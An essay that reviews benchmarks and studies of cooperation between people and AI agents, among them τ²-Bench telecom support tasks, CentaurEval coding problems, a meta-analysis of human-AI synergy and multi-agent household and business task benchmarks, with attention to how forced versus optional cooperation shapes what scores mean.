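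The number of games a pair plays also matters. Sun and colleagues' models started every game with no memory of earlier ones, so their scores measure how well partners do when they first meet. Most of Garrod and Anderson's pairs played at least two games, so they had time to settle on a way of describing the maze and keep using it. An experimenter could give a person and an agent several mazes in a row and let the agent keep the earlier conversations. Other people could play the same mazes with a fresh copy of the agent each time. Comparing the later games in the two conditions would show whether the pairs had built up a shared language or the people had just become better at mazes. Randomly choosing who opens each game would also test whether a clear first message from the agent helps people as much as o3's helped the weaker models.

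## Splitting tools and skills between a person and an AI

A person and an AI can share every fact about a problem and still need each other, because one of them cannot carry out some step. One of them may lack access, as when a support agent cannot restart a phone that is in the caller's hand. One may also lack ability, as when a coding agent has every file and tool a job needs but misreads what the client wants.

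Missing access and missing ability both meet the planning definition of required cooperation, because either way one agent lacks something the plan needs. But a need based on ability lasts only until a model learns the skill, which may take only months, while a need based on access remains even as models improve, unless someone changes the arrangement, for example by letting the phone company control the handset remotely.

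The full-control baseline, which gives an AI everyone's tools and information, helps distinguish a lack of access from a lack of ability. If the AI succeeds, it lacked only access. If it still fails, it lacks some ability, or the task is too hard for anyone.

### Who holds which tools on a support call

The telecom tasks in *τ²-Bench* split the tools between an AI agent and a customer. The agent works for a phone company and has 13 tools for reading and changing the company's records, such as looking up a customer, adding data to a plan or lifting a suspension. The customer has 30 tools, half for checking a simulated phone, such as running a speed test, and half for changing it, such as reseating the SIM card or restarting.

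The company's records and the phone are separate databases, but changes in one can affect the other. If the agent enables roaming on the customer's line, for example, the phone becomes able to roam. An unpaid bill that has cut off the customer's service shows how closely the two can depend on each other:

1. The agent checks that the bill is overdue and sends a payment request.
2. The customer opens the request and pays.
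3. The agent checks that the records now show the bill as paid, then lifts the suspension.
4. The customer restarts the phone, and service returns.

This is reciprocal interdependence in Thompson's sense. Unlike the players at the tilting tray, the two take turns, so timing matters little.

The designers built the tasks from small faults, each with a command that creates it, the tool calls that fix it and a test of the final state. They sorted the faults into 15 groups and combined them into 2,285 tasks. They use 114 of these tasks, with two to nine faults each. A program confirms that a task stays unsolved until every fix is in place.

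That check shows that every fix is necessary, but it does not show that every task needs both players. In the paper's worked example, the phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is loose. The agent can fix neither problem, but the customer can fix both with their own tools. A customer who knew enough about phones could therefore complete the task alone, so cooperation is optional under the formal definition.

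### A customer who waits for instructions

The simulated customer, played by a language model (GPT-4.1 in the original experiments), needs the agent because of the rules it follows. Its instructions might say that it is John Smith, that his phone has had no service for a few hours, and that he will be satisfied when the status bar shows a signal. It may use a tool only when the agent asks, it does one thing at a time, and it volunteers little information. It must base its answers on what the phone's tools return.

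The customer therefore has access to the phone but acts as if it can't diagnose it, while the agent has some ability to diagnose it but no access. The designers wanted this imbalance because a customer who could plan a repair wouldn't need the agent's guidance.

Some tasks also give the customer a persona. One is a 41-year-old office administrator who is comfortable with ordinary phone functions. Another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who panics at the word "reboot" and worries about losing photos. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. When the customer had no persona, they did about as badly as with the librarian, or worse.

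Reviewers found mistakes by the simulated customer in eight of 50 telecom conversations (16%), and three were serious enough to make the task impossible. In the benchmark's retail and airline tasks, where the customer has no tools, 40% and 47% of conversations contained mistakes. The designers attribute the lower telecom rate to the customer's phone, which leaves the model playing the customer less to invent. Making fewer mistakes doesn't make the customer realistic, however, and lack of realism is a general problem with simulated partners.

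### What it costs to guide instead of act

GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the telecom tasks, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, solved 42%. The designers then removed the customer and gave the agent a written summary of the problem and all 43 tools. GPT-4.1's success rate rose by 18 percentage points, to about 52%, and o4-mini's rose by 25 points, to about 67%.

The difficulty of giving instructions is only part of these collaboration gaps. An agent working with a customer also has to get facts from the customer that the written summary would have supplied, and it sometimes fails because the simulated customer makes a mistake.

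In a third condition, the agent still worked with the customer but received the correct sequence of tool calls for both of them. Both models did better than in the ordinary condition, and o4-mini improved more. Some failures in the ordinary condition therefore came from working out the repair during the conversation, as well as from guiding the customer through it.

The gap between working alone and working with a customer was about 30 to 40 points on short tasks and under 20 on the longest. With a customer, the agents solved almost no tasks that needed more than seven actions, but they often failed those tasks alone too, which left less room for their success rate to drop. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that long repairs are easier to explain. GPT-4.1 solved only 52% of tasks with all the tools, which falls well short of Sun and colleagues' rule that the task should be easy for one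 player.

Newer models do much better. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran 50 of the telecom tasks three times each. Gemini 3 Flash solved 91.3%, and two small open models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, solved 94.7% and 95.3%. Since no full-control baseline can exceed 100%, the collaboration gaps of these three models are at most about 5 to 9 points. As in 2025, the agent cannot operate the phone itself, but these models can get the customer to fix it.

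These scores are only loosely comparable with those from 2025, because a different model, GPT-5.2, played the customer and the tasks may have been in the agents' training data. Yang and Shi note that the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model outscored every commercial model they tested, which would be expected if it had been trained on the tasks. Progress is also uneven, since GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved only about a third of the tasks.

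### More agents on the company's side

Yang and Shi mainly wanted to know whether the company would do better with several agents. They replaced the single agent with three copies of the same model: an orchestrator that planned and talked to the customer, a database agent that used the company's tools, and a policy advisor that interpreted the rules. This division is optional, since one agent can hold all the tools except the customer's. It adds to the split between the customer and the company, which may be unavoidable because the customer's tools have to stay with the customer.

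Yang and Shi were testing a rule of thumb from Kim and colleagues, who had studied tasks without a user. The rule predicts that extra agents help when a lone agent succeeds less than about 45% of the time and hurt when it does better. Yang and Shi ran about 7,950 conversations, using six models on the telecom, airline and retail tasks. The team of agents passed basic checks that it was running properly in 13 combinations of model and task type. It did worse than the single agent in 12 of them and tied in the other.

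Only two of the 13 were clearly below 45%, both in telecom. GPT-5 nano fell from 32.7% alone to 19.3% as a team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite fell from 34.0% to 12.0%. When Yang and Shi removed the limit on how much text the team could generate, the Flash-Lite team matched the single agent but typically generated 5.5 times as much text. The GPT-5 nano team still scored 10 points lower than the single agent.

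On average, about three-quarters of the loss came from conversations in which the team reached its limit. The orchestrator also could not see the definitions of the database agent's tools, and it sometimes ordered the use of tools that did not exist. The database agent carried out only 25% of the orders to change records exactly as written, compared with the 90% standard Yang and Shi had set. When they showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the figure rose to 13 of 18 orders, but they did not repeat the main experiment. A better-built team might therefore lose less.

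They also tried a single agent that planned and reviewed each step, with the same limit as the team. On the two low-scoring telecom combinations, it solved 27.3% with GPT-5 nano and 36.0% with Flash-Lite, close to the ordinary single agent and clearly better than the team. The team therefore did worse either because the work was divided or because the tools were hidden from the planner, not because of the extra planning.

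The second possibility matters for any task that splits tools. A player who plans for two needs to know what the partner can do, even if the player can't do those things. The telecom agent's instructions list everything the customer can do on their phone. Without that list, the agent might score low only because it did not know what to ask for.

### Coding problems chosen because models fail them

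*CentaurEval* (Luo, Ni and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released as HAI-Eval, splits a job by ability instead. Its 45 templates for "Collaboration-Necessary" programming problems cover software development, machine learning and data science at three levels of difficulty. A program fills in details such as company names and data sizes to turn each template into many different problems.

Most tasks start from a fairly standard puzzle. An easy one is to count the whole numbers from 0 to n that read the same forwards and backwards in binary, as 5 does (101). Luo and colleagues then add vague requirements, diagrams, business rules and old code with little documentation to mislead the model. They also add repetitive code, unfamiliar algorithms and a 60-minute limit to slow the person down.

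They state the goal as two conditions:

Pr(AI solves the task) ≤ θ

E[score of person with AI] − E[score of person alone] ≥ δ

Here θ is a success rate close to zero and δ is a worthwhile improvement. The AI must almost always fail alone, but the person only has to do worse alone than with help. A problem can meet both conditions even if a good programmer can solve it alone, so "Collaboration-Necessary" is a weaker condition than required cooperation.

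To enforce the first condition, the researchers kept a template only if Claude Sonnet 4 solved at most one of 20 versions, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved at most one of ten.

One problem from the study illustrates the obstacles. It requires a program that removes matching pairs from a grid, after which the remaining pieces fall and may form new pairs. The only guidance on what happens when a column empties is that gravity should work as it does in an old program supplied with the task. That program contains the answer, but it uses a search method far too slow to pass the tests.

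Working alone, the AI copied the slow method and ran out of time. The participant told it to ignore that method and keep removing any pair it could find. The new program was still too slow because it rescanned the whole grid after every move. The AI then suggested rechecking only the rows and columns that had changed, and wrote about 200 lines of code. The participant found most of the remaining bugs, the AI corrected them, and the solution passed.

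### People alone, models alone and both together

The 45 participants were students and recent graduates who regularly used AI to write code. Each attempted two problems alone and two with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran Claude Sonnet 4. For comparison, Luo and colleagues had Copilot attempt 450 problems, first with no help and then with a researcher who fixed only technical faults, such as a missing software package. The table shows the share of problems solved completely.

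| | Easy | Medium | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 36.7% | 13.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 1.3% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 with technical faults fixed | 4.0% | 2.7% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| People with Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.3% | 26.7% | 23.3% | 31.1% |

Four other models also worked alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 0.2% of the problems, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o solved none.

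Working with the AI produced a modest gain. Participants made 90 attempts in each condition and succeeded 17 times alone and 28 times with the AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). Nearly half of the extra successes came on hard problems, where the count rose from two to seven out of 30 attempts.

Luo and colleagues conclude that collaboration solves tasks that neither people nor models can solve alone. Participants succeeded 17 times unaided, which counts against this as a general claim. No participant tried the same problem both ways, so some of the 28 joint successes were probably on problems that the same person could have solved alone. Only the gain of about 12 percentage points should be attributed to the AI.

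The AI also read and wrote about four times as much text in the joint sessions as in its solo attempts. This probably doesn't explain the gain, because ten solo attempts per problem raised Claude Sonnet 4's success rate only to 3.1%, so the people evidently contributed something that more attempts did not.

According to the session logs, the person often contributed by working out what the problem required. Pairs failed when the person accepted the AI's initial misreading of the problem or let it pursue a wrong approach for more than 40 minutes before checking. Twenty-three participants, including 12 of the 15 best performers, reported that the AI had suggested a fundamentally different approach. Such suggestions may improve performance, or stronger programmers may be better at getting and using them.

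### How long the models' weakness will last

The models' very low scores are weak evidence of a general limit on what AI can do, though Luo and colleagues take them as a sign that models "hit a wall of higher-order reasoning". The researchers had already discarded any template that Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro solved too often, so those models were bound to score close to zero on what remained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o were not used in the selection, so their scores are better evidence, though neither was a stronger model.

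Luo and colleagues recognise that the need for a person depends on the model. They tested the models that Copilot's agent mode supported in July 2025, which did not include o3 or GPT-5. It is unclear how today's models would do on the same problems, but coding agents have improved a great deal. *FrontierCS 2* (2026) removes a research paper's contribution from its code and asks an agent to write a replacement that performs as well. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 58% of its attempts. Those tasks test different skills, so a model that does well on them could still misread a vague request. Even so, a score of 0.7% from mid-2025 is weak evidence that a person is still necessary.

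Many of the obstacles look temporary. Luo and colleagues made some descriptions wordier than necessary so that models would find them hard to follow. In the grid problem, the old program contained the missing rule, so a model that read the program carefully could find the rule without copying the slow search.

A designer could make the dependence last by giving the missing rule only to the person. Then no model, however capable, could reliably solve the problem without asking. This would replace the gap in ability with split information, as in the half-map mazes. It would also change what the experiment measures, because participants would only have to pass on a fact, whereas Luo and colleagues wanted to see how people work out unclear requirements.

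If a study is about the person's reasoning, the designer has to accept that newer models will be able to do more of the task alone. Every new study should therefore run the current model alone on the same problems. Replacing the problems it can solve would keep the person necessary, but scores from different years would no longer be comparable.

### Comparing a team with its better member

Outside this kind of task, combining people and AI often makes results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each, they compared the combination with whichever of the two did better alone:

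synergy = T − max(H, A)

where T is the score of the person and AI together, H is the person's score alone and A is the AI's. To combine different kinds of score, they divided each difference by the spread of scores in the experiment, which gives a measure called Hedges' g. The average was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but on average it would have been better to use only the stronger partner.

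The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they scored only 69%. When the same experimenters used photographs of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Across all the experiments, g was 0.46 when people were better alone and −0.54 when the AI was. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

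These findings do not apply to tasks that require cooperation. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that reported how the person and the AI each did alone, and they state that their analysis leaves out tasks that one or both cannot do alone. If the design makes the solo scores H and A both zero, synergy equals the team score T, so a team that wins even one game beats its better member, and the comparison can no longer show that working together did harm.

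Hedges' g can even make a poor team look good. Suppose a team wins a share p of its games and a lone player always loses. With equal numbers of games in each condition, and leaving out a small correction for sample size,

g = p / √(p(1 − p)/2) = √(2p / (1 − p))

Even a team that wins only 5% of its games gets a g of about 0.32, which is higher than the average of 0.19 that Vaccaro and colleagues found for creative tasks such as writing.

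*CentaurEval* is a fairer test because people could solve some of the problems alone, so the synergy could have been negative. People solved 31.1% of the problems with AI and 18.9% without it, a synergy of about 12 percentage points. But the selection of templates favoured a gain. Luo and colleagues kept only problems that models failed, which made people the stronger partner, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations usually help when that is the case. If a newer model solved 60% of the problems alone and people working with it solved 50%, the synergy would be −10 points, even if the people had contributed as much as before.

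Dividing the tools also removes the need to choose between the person's judgment and the AI's, a choice that probably causes many of the losses in the meta-analysis. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, so the person could wrongly overrule the AI or wrongly follow it. Only three experiments assigned each partner different parts of the job in advance, and their average effect (g = 0.22) is too uncertain to show whether this helps. On a support call, the agent cannot operate the customer's phone and the customer cannot change the company's records, so neither can take over the other's part. Misunderstood instructions and steps done in the wrong order can still hurt their performance. Researchers can measure these losses by comparing the pair's score with the full-control baseline, but not with the solo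 scores, which are zero.

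## What forced cooperation leaves out

A person at the tilting tray cannot choose to work without the agent. This makes the tray useful for studying how two players coordinate, but not whether they would want to. Outside the laboratory, cooperation is usually optional. A programmer can write a function alone or ask a coding agent for it, and an agent with an unclear instruction can guess or ask. A task that requires cooperation cannot show whether a partner would offer help, when it would let a better-placed partner take over, or whether working together is worth the effort.

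It is especially hard to judge whether collaboration on these tasks was worth the effort. Each partner scores zero alone, so any joint win counts as an improvement in Vaccaro and colleagues' comparison with the better partner, however much effort it took.

The reply to this objection is that forcing cooperation makes the score interpretable. If an agent in an open kitchen ignores the onions its partner leaves on the counter, it may be unable to coordinate, or it may have judged correctly that fetching its own is quicker. The comparison of Overcooked layouts showed that the score in such a kitchen does little to distinguish these explanations. When neither partner can complete the task alone, a pair that does well must be able to work together. This justifies forced cooperation for measuring ability, but studying what partners choose to do requires a task that lets them work separately.

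### Required steps and useful help

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a way to find those choices. Its method for designing robots that work with people separates "hard" dependence, which the job requires, from "soft" dependence, which is an opportunity to do the job better. Warning a colleague to watch their step is an example of soft dependence, since the colleague might have been fine without the warning.

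This resembles the distinction between required and optional cooperation, but it applies to each step of a job, so a task that requires cooperation can still include optional help. In Forced Coordination, one cook has to pass onions over the counter but can choose whether to put them where the other cook will have the shortest walk.

The main tool is an interdependence analysis table. The designer breaks the job into steps, lists what each step requires, and rates every team member twice, using colours:

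- **As the performer:** green means able to do the step, yellow not fully reliable, orange some ability but not enough, and red no ability.
- **As a supporter:** red means unable to help, orange that the help is required, yellow that it would make the step more reliable, and green that it would make it more efficient.

Johnson's team used the method in a 2013 robotics competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In one task, a remote operator directed a simulated humanoid robot to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve, with a network delay of at least half a second. The table below describes four steps in picking up the hose.

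| Step | Robot | Operator | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the hose | Cannot do it | Finds it easy on video | A way for the operator to show the robot where the hose is |
| Take a step | Has to do it | Can add little because of the delay | Walking software that works without help |
| Position the hand | Not fully reliable | Not fully reliable | Ways for each to help the other |
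| Check the grip | Cannot do it | Can do it with a good view | A view of the hand from any angle |

The first and last rows of the table show hard dependence, and the third shows soft dependence because either partner might manage alone. For each kind of help the designer decides to support, the designer then asks what the partners must be able to see of each other, what they must be able to predict, and how one can direct the other. For the hand, the team built a virtual arm that the operator could drag into place and that turned red if the real arm could not reach that position.

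The table also helped to explain why replaying a successful grasp from a recorded script often failed. The robot could not check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator pause, change, repeat or skip steps. Over five hose runs in the competition, they used about 50 scripts. Half ran without intervention. Eight failed, but the operator and robot recovered every time.

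Help can be valuable even when people rarely use it. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through the virtual arm and the rest by controlling individual joints. According to Johnson and colleagues, three of the five runs would have failed without joint control. Their team won the competition with 52 points to the runner-up's 39, but the teams differed in too many ways to attribute the win to the design method alone.

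### Letting a model decide who moves

In *Who Takes the Lead?*, the October 2026 maze study described earlier, Li and colleagues let a language model decide who moves on each turn. The model can move its own character or give the turn to the person, with or without suggesting a direction.

The experimenters varied how useful the person was by changing the starting positions. They define the person's advantage as

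Δ = d_A − d_H

where d_A and d_H are the shortest distances to the target for the model's character and the person's. Δ was −2, 0 or +2. The closer character always started five steps away and the other five or seven, so either could finish alone within the ten-turn limit. The prompt did not state the distances. Each of the four human players completed 120 games.

The table shows how often each model kept the first turn for itself. Selectivity is the average of the first two percentages, minus the third.

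| Model | Model closer | Equal | Person closer | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 17.5% | 82.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 100% | 100% | 17.5% | 82.5 |
| Command A+ | 95% | 97.5% | 22.5% | 73.8 |
| Command R | 70% | 45% | 57.5% | 0 |

Keeping a turn by mistake did little harm to the strong models' results. When the person was closer, games with Qwen took 5.18 turns on average, against a minimum of five. This is consistent with Qwen wasting one turn in 17.5% of games and then letting the person finish. The success rate would not show these mistakes, because Qwen's team won every game.

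No model gave away the first turn without suggesting a direction. These suggestions were usually worth making because the models could see the whole maze, while the person saw only the area around their own character, so they don't necessarily show reluctance to give up control. The person's only advantage was a shorter route, so the experiment shows whether a model makes use of a well-placed partner but not whether it defers to one who knows more. Swapping the two views would test whether it defers.

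The prompt also called the person a "teammate" without saying that they were human, so a model might behave differently if it knew.

### Whether a second agent is worth its cost

Comparing one agent with several is unfair if each agent gets the same resources, because the team has more in total. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) therefore fixes the total. It has 96 household tasks in a simulated apartment, each in two versions. In the parallel version, every agent can enter every room, so cooperation is optional. In the sequential version, each agent can enter only its own rooms, so agents have to pass objects to one another.

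In the main parallel tests, a team shares 60 steps, so one agent gets all 60, two get 30 each, and five get 12 each. If a job takes one agent 40 steps, two agents can each do half of it in 20 and have ten steps each to spare if they get in each other's way.

Most models did better with a second agent, but the gain varied widely. In one comparison, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 90.6% to 91.7%, or one extra task out of 96. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model went from 58.3% to 75.0%, or 16 extra tasks. The InternVL3.5 models, which did well alone, did worse with a second agent.

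Teams generally improved up to a moderate size and then declined. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to conflicts, such as two agents trying to grab the same object. The shared budget of 60 steps may also contribute, since it gives each of five agents only 12, which may be too few for some errands even with perfect coordination. Giving each agent 60 steps would solve this, but a team of five would then have 300. A fixed total tests whether extra agents are worth the steps they use, while a fixed number per agent tests whether they get more done in the same time.

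Agents also use computing power to send messages, and a limit on steps does not count this use. In *MAC-Bench*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead limited tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. They compared a single agent with four multi-agent systems on 48 business and software tasks. Each task had a limit of 5, 10 or 15 million tokens, which was the same for all systems and included every message between agents.

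Only one system, Meta-Team, achieved more of the tasks' goals than the single agent. It averaged 22.6% against 17.7% when both used GPT-6 Luna, and 23.9% against 21.9% with DeepSeek-Flash. The other three averaged between 5% and 10%. No system fully completed more than three tasks. Meta-Team had adapted its team on separate practice tasks, which may explain part of its small lead. Each system tried each task only once.

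Although the parts of these tasks depend on one another, a single agent can do them all, so cooperation is optional. Dividing the work creates new chances for error. In one task, different Meta-Team agents handled bookings and calendars for 20 volunteers, and even after corrections, the booking and calendar dates didn't match for six of them. A lone agent could make the same mistake, but it wouldn't have to rely on another agent for the date.

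A task that makes cooperation optional also needs enough separate work for a second agent to do. Chen and colleagues examined 50 tasks from each of three popular agent benchmarks and found that 98% of those from GAIA and SWE-bench Verified, and 74% of those from Terminal-Bench 2.0, were mostly a single line of work. An agent may be right to decline help on such a task.

Both studies used only AI agents. A study with people would need to measure their time separately from token use, because there is no obvious way to convert one into the other.

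### How much control people want

People may also care about how a partner works, even when the score is the same. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) had 116 people play Overcooked with an agent that had two adjustable settings, one for delivering dishes and one for putting onions in pots. Each setting could encourage the behavior, discourage it, or leave it neutral. In some rounds people chose the settings, in others they could see but not change them, and in the rest they could not see them.

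After each round, people rated their partner on a 21-point scale. The first two rows below show how many rating points higher their ratings were than with hidden settings, after adjusting for the team's score. Teams scored one point per dish, and the last row shows the effect of one additional point on the rating.

| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings visible but fixed | +1.76 | +0.39 | +0.18 |
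| Person chose the settings | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| One more dish | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Seeing the agent's settings was enough to make it feel more predictable, but the effects on how effective and enjoyable to work with it seemed could have been due to chance. Choosing the settings raised those two ratings as well, by about as much as delivering one more dish did. When people could pick a partner for the last round, most were likely to choose the one they could control.

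In three of the five kitchens, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez see this as some evidence that people valued predictability over score. But people had only three rounds in each kitchen to try nine combinations of settings, so many may not have known which scored best.

In the Forced Coordination layout, most people encouraged the agent to do both jobs, because only the agent could reach the pots and the serving counter. The layout gave people little opportunity to act on a preference for a more predictable partner.

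### Programs that stand in for people

Many studies replace the human partner with a program because people are slow and expensive to recruit. In games, the usual substitute is a proxy trained to imitate people. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests its proxies in Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The proxies predicted human moves well in games they had not trained on. Their general habits over 50,000 games also closely matched those of people, but in those games the proxies played with copies of themselves. People may behave differently with an unfamiliar AI partner, so testing with people is still necessary. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its Overcooked agents with both proxies and real people.

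Language models that play customers raise similar doubts. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people take the customer's part in 165 tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, and compared them with 31 simulated customers. They score the similarity of each habit as

100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

where M is how often the simulator shows the habit and H is how often people do. If people complain in 10% of conversations and the simulator in 30%, the similarity is 100 × 20 / 40 = 50. An overall index combines these scores with how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings match. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7.

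The simulators were too cooperative. They gave complete information early, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people would object. Zhou and colleagues found that this "easy mode" raised agents' success rates above the rates they achieved with people. Early disclosure is a particular problem for tasks with split information. *UserProxyBench* (2026) gives the example of a simulated customer who volunteers a phone number before the agent asks for it, which removes a step the task was meant to test.

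*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The simulations overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones, so researchers cannot correct the error by subtracting a constant from every score. The simulations were the poorest substitute for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. Changing the model that simulated the customer shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

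Even the people in these studies were role-playing. Zhou and colleagues paid participants to act out a customer's problem from a written description, and someone whose own flight had been cancelled might be less patient.

### Games that end too soon

A short game with real people is still not much like a job. In another experiment, McDonald and Gonzalez had people spend 45 seconds with each of two agents, then asked which they preferred. Rounds this short can show whether an agent is easy to work with at first, but the benefits of some cooperation take longer to appear.

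Suppose two cooks need 30 seconds to agree on where to leave onions, and the agreement saves them 3 seconds per soup. They need ten soups to make up that time, and a 45-second round ends long before then. They do better in the short game by skipping the agreement, and a researcher might conclude that coordination isn't worth the time it takes.

Short games also rarely include the unusual problems where a partner helps most. Johnson's team had up to 30 minutes for each attempt at the hose task, which left time for things to go wrong and for the operator to fix them. With a one-minute version, the team might have concluded that nobody needed to control individual joints.

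### Running the same task both ways

A designer can study both ability and choice by making two versions of one task. *MECoBench* does this by restricting which rooms agents can enter, but its sequential version also allows 80 steps instead of 60, so the scores are not directly comparable. A better-controlled pair could use a kitchen like Forced Coordination, with the same recipe, time limit and agent in both versions. The counter would run from wall to wall in the version that requires cooperation and have a gap that either cook can walk through in the version that makes it optional.

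Comparing the two versions helps to explain what an agent does in the open kitchen:

| | Uses the counter when it could walk | Walks instead |
|---|---|---|
| **Does well when the counter is closed** | It can cooperate and chooses to | It can cooperate, so check whether walking was quicker |
| **Does badly when the counter is closed** | Its handovers may be accidental, or the person may be making them work | It may be unable to cooperate, so its choice reveals little |

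The designer should also move the gap from round to round, so that the walk is sometimes short and sometimes long. Suppose one agent takes 80% of the onions a person offers when the walk is long and 20% when it is short, while another takes 50% in both cases. If the two kinds of round are equally common, both agents accept half of the offers overall, but the first agent's selectivity is 60 percentage points and the second's is zero.

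Researchers need to run the solo baselines for every position of the gap, because they show how much a pair could gain by working together. Half of the participants should start with the open kitchen and half with the closed one, since people who have just spent ten minutes passing onions may keep doing so out of habit.
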